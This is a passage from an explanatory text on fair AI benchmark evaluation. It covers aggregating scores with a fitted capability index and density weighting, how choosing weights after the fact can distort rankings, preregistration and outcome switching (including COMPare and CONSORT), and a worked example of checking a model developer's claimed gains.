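C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ keeps scores between 0 and 100% and flattens at both ends, where a benchmark is too hard or too easy to distinguish between models.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, an easy benchmark that they gave a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to fix the scale, the formula predicts scores of 85% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 22% and 79%. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 8 points on one benchmark and 58 on the other, and a plain average of scores would ignore this.

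A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. If many models have taken both benchmarks and nearly all score lower on the second, the method estimates that the second is harder and gives more weight to a good score on it.

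The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is not true. The formula implies that a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark, so it can't represent two models when one is better at coding and the other is better with images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

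The single score is still useful for broad comparisons. Ho and colleagues checked it against another measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. The score is less reliable for ranking close rivals with different strengths.

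Epoch AI uses the index to track progress over periods too long for any single benchmark to cover. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly make up for the limits of a single number. Adding new models or benchmarks means refitting the whole index, so a model's score can shift even if its own results haven't changed, and two nearly tied models could swap places.

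### Duplicate benchmarks

If a leaderboard averages its benchmarks equally, listing one of them twice doubles its weight. Including a near-duplicate has almost the same effect. Sha and Zhao studied Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the top model dropped to fourth and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

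Majority voting has the same weakness. HELM's four accuracy measures nearly always agree, so an evaluator who combines them with time and length gives accuracy four of the six votes. The cycles mostly disappear, but only because accuracy then decides almost every vote.

Dropping one of each similar pair would fix the weights but throw away data. A second benchmark of the same skill has its own items, so it reduces the chance error in measuring that skill. Lin and Lin therefore keep all the benchmarks and give less weight to those that resemble others. Their density weighting works as follows:

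1. A language model turns each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions are close together.
2. For every pair of benchmarks, a formula turns the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. Each benchmark's density is the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself.
4. Its weight is 1 divided by its density.

A benchmark that resembles no other has a density of 1 and keeps its full weight. Five identical benchmarks each have a density of 5, so each gets a fifth of its full weight and together they count as one.

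To test this, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to WildScores, their collection of developer-reported scores, and ranked the models again. They repeated the test with eight benchmarks. The average model moved 5.91 places under plain averaging, 1.95 under a fitted scale much like Epoch's with equal weights, and 0.63 when they added density weighting. Density weighting doesn't protect every model, since the largest move under it was 44 places.

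Density weighting can backfire when models report different benchmarks. If a benchmark has four copies and a developer reports only the original, that score gets a fifth of its normal weight, even though the developer gained no extra weight from the copies. When only 25% of the models with the original score also had scores on the copies, models moved by 0.76 places in the ranking with density weighting and 0.68 without it. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks in WildScores, the share of models that also report the most similar benchmark is that low.

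Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the density separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reports. The average move at 25% overlap then fell to 0.15 places. They developed this version later and tested it mainly on exact copies, so its value for merely similar benchmarks is less certain. Neither version clearly improved predictions of how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Density weighting is mainly useful for stopping repeated benchmarks from distorting a ranking.

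### Choosing the weights after seeing the scores

An evaluator who picks the weights or the rule after seeing the results can often pick the winner too. On Formal Logic, a different set of weights puts each of the three models first:

| Weights for accuracy, time and length | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | **0.61** | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.46 | **0.59** | 0.49 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.72 | 0.23 | **0.75** |

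The same freedom can turn noise into an apparent improvement. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally good older one on 20 independent benchmarks with equal standard errors. If the developer fixes the weights in advance, the weighted mean has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the new model. If the developer can choose any weights afterwards and tests the result as if they had been fixed, the chance is about 92%. The weights that most favor the new model are proportional to its lead on each benchmark, and zero where it trails. Reporting only the single best benchmark gives a 40% chance, much lower because it doesn't combine all the lucky results. Evaluators would struggle to justify such extreme weights, but they could easily defend milder versions.

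The choice of rule for combining scores gives similar freedom. Rofin and colleagues ranked systems on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, using seven alternatives to the plain mean. Three of the seven put a different system first than the mean did.

### Testing a ranking by varying the weights

Readers can't always find out when someone chose the weights, but anyone with the separate scores can check how much the weights affect the ranking. The simplest method is to rank the models with thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each model comes first. Sha and Zhao did this with 10,000 sets for the Open LLM Leaderboard. When every split of the weights was equally likely, the top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The top model changed in 12% of trials when the weights stayed fairly close to equal.

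The second figure is more relevant to a leaderboard whose benchmarks are about equally important, because the first includes weightings that nearly ignore some of them. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which weights are reasonable. It also helps to recompute the ranking with each measure left out in turn, because Sha and Zhao found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use financial tools, dropping any one of the nine measures left the same three of the 13 models at the top.

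Changing how measures are combined often leaves only part of a ranking unchanged. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how language models change register when the prompt changes, reports that the same four models ranked highest under every combined score it tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, the ranking based on only two components of the score had a correlation of only 0.50 with the original ranking. The main finding, that simple statistical models fitted to the same respondents beat every language model, was the same under every weighting.

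Close scores need the most caution. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) re-scored models using only the test items that showed little sign of favouring one family of models over another. The overall rankings barely changed, but on four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped places. This was well above the rate for random subsets of items with a similar make-up.

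One model is ahead of another under every set of positive weights only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Rodemann and Blocher use this condition to rank one method above another. For any other pair, some set of weights would produce a tie or reverse the order, and the evaluator has to explain why those weights are unreasonable.

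## Registering the plan, reporting every result and checking a report

A deciding criterion, a correction or a set of weights prevents selection only if the evaluator chose it before seeing the results. Registration lets other people check this. The evaluator deposits the plan with a third party, such as OSF or AsPredicted. These websites record the time and let the evaluator keep the plan private until publication.

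Evaluators can also publish a plan's hash, a short code computed from the file, to show later that the plan hasn't changed. Altering even one character of the file produces a different hash. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how rankings depend on evaluation choices, fixed its plan this way on 3 October 2026 and lists later changes in a dated ledger. The plan discloses that three of the 13 training runs in one experiment had already taken place.

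### What a plan contains

A plan for a model evaluation needs to include the deciding criterion, the limits for guardrails, the family of tests and the correction applied to it, the rule for combining scores, the test data, the exclusions and the stopping point. The following example, for the malaria blood-cell model, is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the laboratory replace version 1 of the model with version 2? |
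| Deciding criterion | Net benefit at a cut-off of 10%. The 95% interval for version 2's gain must lie above zero. |
| Guardrails | Recall at each clinic: the interval must exclude a fall of 3 points. Speed: at least 95% of images within 2 seconds. |
| Other measures | ROC area, Brier score, recall, precision and specificity. One family of five, tested with Holm's correction at 5%, and only if the criterion passes. |
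| Aggregation rule | The plain average of the two clinics' net benefit. No other combined score. |
| Test data | 20,000 cells from 400 new patients at clinics C and D. The hospital's statistician holds the labels. Intervals come from resampling whole patients. |
| Exclusions | Images that two technicians, who can't see the models' answers, both call unreadable. If a model gives no valid answer, one rerun, then a wrong answer. |
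| Stopping point | One analysis, after the 400th patient or on 30 June, whichever comes first. |
| Earlier knowledge | The developers have tested both versions at clinics A and B. Nobody has run either at C or D. |
| Publication | All results by 30 September, whatever they are. |

The stopping point matters because each look at the results is another chance of a false positive. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will declare a difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time.

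Evaluators must also set the guardrail limits before the evaluation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a good average can hide a misplaced decimal point. Its limits apply to the upper end of the interval for the error rate, so a system can't pass just because a small sample happened to contain no errors.

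The entry on earlier knowledge shows readers how much the evaluator already knew. *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* (Langener, Siepe and colleagues, 2024) includes such an entry for researchers who work with existing data.

A vague entry in a registered plan does little to prevent selective reporting. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) offer a form with sample answers about predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For measures of success, the sample answer is precision among the 100 most likely cases "OR" the area under the ROC curve. They probably meant to illustrate the possible answers, but in a real plan that "or" would let the researcher report whichever measure looked better.

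The plan also has to define the task. In earlier research on social media, a model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts are shared that often. When the task was to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who registered the dataset but not the task could have published either result.

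### Sealed test data and a second data set

In the example, the hospital's statistician holds the labels so that the developers can't fit the model to them, even by accident. Many machine-learning contests keep the answers secret for the same reason. A test set gives a fair score only once, because if the developers change the model after a disappointing result and retest it on the same items, the new score partly reflects what they learned from the old one.

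Sealing the test data is more reliable than trusting researchers not to reuse it. Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students, all machine-learning researchers, use their registration form in a prediction exercise, then asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that used the test data again, such as trying different settings, although they had just heard the purpose of registration explained. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is.

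Researchers often can't describe the final model before training it, so the registration form has two parts. Before training, they register the question, data, measures and baselines. Before testing, they add the details of the finished model, state whether anyone has seen the test data, and declare any changes to the first part.

A model that keeps changing after the test is harder to evaluate. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a system for writing and revising content. Its developers fixed the test cases, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited how many times they could modify the system, and kept a record of every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal test cases, they could no longer use them to confirm a later version. Each new version therefore needs fresh test data, which may be expensive.

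A second data set is also the best way to check a surprising result. If the evaluator tests only the winning measure on new data, a false win has a 2.5% chance of passing again. This cuts the risk of a false win among 20 independent measures from 40% to about 1%. The second score also isn't inflated by picking the best of 20.

Randomly splitting 1,000 cells into two halves makes scores less precise, raising the standard error of an 80% score from 1.3 to 1.8 points. Because both halves come from the same clinics, comparing them can show that a result was due to luck, but not that the model fails at other clinics.

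### What registration can't do

If the data and models are already public, anyone can run the analysis privately, find a flattering version and register it afterwards, so a registration date alone is weak evidence that the plan came before the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, follows good practice by posting a plan on OSF and listing departures from it. It states that the plan predates the preprint, but readers also need to know whether the plan predates the results.

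Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a form of preregistration for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher registers the prompts, the settings, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, and then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards, so the prompts can't be tuned to that model in advance.

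They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false result when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The false result disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

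The diet figure is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear by chance alone. But confirmation is supposed to remove chance results as well as manipulated ones. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false result with the previous model, six did not produce one with the next model, Grok 4.20.

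Someone comparing two particular models can't wait for a different model, but can achieve the same purpose with new data, such as questions written or patients enrolled after the registration date.

Registration doesn't improve a bad plan either. As Hofman and colleagues point out, a researcher can register a measure that has little to do with success in practice, or an unrepresentative test set. A researcher can also depart from the plan and hope that nobody checks the paper against it.

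### Switched outcomes in medical trials

Medicine has the most experience with registration, which the law requires for clinical trials in the United States and many other places. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the outcomes in the paper with a protocol written before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, with the registry entry. They counted a change as correct if the paper declared it. When they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

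| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Secondary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
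| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

87% of the trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy. That figure includes trials that only left out a minor secondary outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the discrepancies changed any conclusions. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left at least one primary outcome out of the paper entirely. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the eight that looked at the effect of switching outcomes, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

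The *New England Journal* defended itself by saying it had no space for every secondary outcome, but the papers it published added an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes each. It also said that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol themselves, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s defence was that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a problem for the people who run the registries.

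The editors of *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They are right that a trial should sometimes change its outcomes, but the reporting rules already allow this if the paper declares and explains the changes. *Annals* papers declared only 6% of their new outcomes as new.

The team knows of two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies it reported. It also declared that it had added two outcomes to its own study after planning it.

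The rules in question are the CONSORT guidelines, which list what a report of a randomised trial should include. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, updated them to 30 items. Among other things, authors should now:

- give the registry, the registration number and the date;
- say where readers can find the protocol, the statistical plan, the data and the code;
- define each outcome fully, including the time point and how they summarise it;
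- report important changes, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons;
- give the result for every primary and secondary outcome, with the number of participants and an interval for the effect;
- separate planned analyses from later ones, and discuss the number of analyses as a limitation where it matters.

These items would expose most of the switching that COMPare found, if authors followed them. But CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing the earlier version, and the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review in which endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 items more completely than other journals, but this may be because better journals are more likely to endorse the guidelines.

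### Proposals for AI

AI research has much weaker rules. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says that AI research venues do not require registration and argues that they should. It acknowledges that researchers in other fields find registration stressful and say it lengthens projects, though they generally recommend it. In 2020 and 2021, two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a stricter system where reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. That system needs qualified reviewers for every plan, while ordinary registration needs only someone to record the date.

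The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which has a 27-item checklist for medical prediction models, asks authors to list every performance measure they used, explain why they used it, and give details of the protocol and registration. Authors can comply with the last part by stating that they had no protocol and didn't register the study. This is a weak requirement, but readers at least learn when there is no plan to check the measures against.

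Companies that test models for dangerous abilities have an incentive to report low scores, unlike companies advertising a capable model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One of its 28 criteria is that the developer states which results would have changed its conclusion about the risk. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered these conditions, either in public or with a credible third party.

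Their sample text includes such a rule. An invented developer moves the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, or raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The developer sent this rule to the British and American government testing institutes before running the tests. Developers can also send such institutes details that are too dangerous to publish.

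In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard, which all three reviewers had helped write. None of the reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. All three came out before the standard did, so the finding describes a gap in early practice more than a failure to follow a rule.

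They also found a case where the choice of test version hid an improvement. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators later ran a harder version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, though OpenAI can't be blamed for not following a recommendation that appeared after its report.

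*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for describing evaluations, includes a question about whether the designers published a dated plan before building the evaluation. Such a plan would cover how they chose the test tasks, and that choice can favour one model as much as the choice of measure can.

### Reporting every result

A full report gives every measure the evaluator computed, including the unfavourable ones, with an interval and the numbers of test items and runs. It also states how many model versions, prompts, settings and subgroups the evaluator tried, because a reader can't correct for comparisons the report omits. If a result is missing, the report gives the reason, such as a faulty benchmark or a test that cost too much. Krishnamachari suggests adding a short passage on where the new method doesn't help, which reviewers will find more credible than results that favour the method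 on every measure.

Evaluators should report exactly how they obtained each score. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over five runs under standard conditions. The same model scores 63.7% when it has extra software and more computing time, and only the best of its five attempts counts.

The most useful addition is a file of item-level results, with a row for each test item that gives the model's answer or probability, the correct answer and the score. Suppose a report gives only the total scores, with the old model labelling 800 of 1,000 cells correctly and the new one 820. If the new model got all of the old model's 800 cells right and 20 more, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.0001. If the two models never made a mistake on the same cell, it gives 0.33. Readers need the item-level results to tell these cases apart.

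Readers who have the predicted probability and correct answer for each item can also calculate measures that the developer left out, such as net benefit at their own cut-off. They can resample the items to get confidence intervals, or check a subgroup if the file shows which items belong to it.

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing everything, because test questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models and medical records are private. The developer can instead publish only the scores, with a code in place of each question. This is enough for paired tests and resampling but not for most new measures. For those, an independent tester could hold the full file and answer requests.

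### Checking someone else's report

A reader can check most reports in five steps:

1. Count the measures, including any settings, subgroups and model versions mentioned in footnotes and appendices.
2. Compare the list with the developer's previous report and note any measures that have disappeared.
3. Find the plan, check its date, and see whether the headline measure is the deciding criterion. If there is no plan, treat the headline as the best of all the measures.
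4. Recompute the correction, using the full number of comparisons.
5. Look for scores from testers who don't profit from the result.

Suppose a developer announces that Model 5 is "significantly better at office work, coding and science" than Model 4, and publishes this table. The reader has added the p-values, calculated from each gain divided by its standard error.

| Benchmark | Model 4 | Model 5 | Gain | Standard error of gain | p-value |
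|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 55.0% | 59.8% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.0014 |
| Coding | 61.0% | 64.0% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Science questions | 72.0% | 74.2% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| Mathematics | 80.5% | 81.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| Long documents | 68.0% | 68.6% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Image questions | 70.4% | 69.9% | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.68 |

The table has six rows, but according to a footnote, the developer ran each benchmark at three effort settings and shows only the highest, so there were at least 18 comparisons.

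Model 4's report had eight benchmarks. Factual questions and translation are missing from the new table, and the developer doesn't explain why. Translation may have become too easy, but that wouldn't explain dropping the factual questions, on which Model 4 scored only 48%.

The developer registered a plan two months before the release. It specified the highest effort setting, so the reader can ignore the other two settings. But the plan also named the average gain over all eight benchmarks as the deciding criterion, which the announcement doesn't mention.

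The reader can still work out how low the missing scores would have to be for Model 5 to miss the criterion. The six published gains add up to 11.1 points. If each missing gain has a standard error of 1.2 points and the benchmarks are independent, the sum of all eight gains has a standard error of about 3.5, so the sum must be above 6.8 points to be significant. Model 5 therefore meets the criterion unless its scores on the two missing benchmarks fell by more than 4.3 points in total.

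The next step is to correct for the number of benchmarks. With eight benchmarks, Holm's first limit is 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and office tasks pass. The second limit is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so coding fails and science fails with it. The gain on office tasks would pass even if the developer had run 36 tests, but the other two claims in the announcement need more evidence.

Finally, the reader finds an independent tester who has run both models. On a different set of office tasks, Model 5 leads by 2.9 points instead of 4.8. Some shrinkage is normal for the largest of several gains. On the factual questions, Model 5 scores 3.0 points lower than Model 4. If the developer's own result was similar, Model 5 can have lost at most 1.3 points on translation and still meet the criterion. The reader needs that score to settle the question, so the next step is to ask the developer for it.
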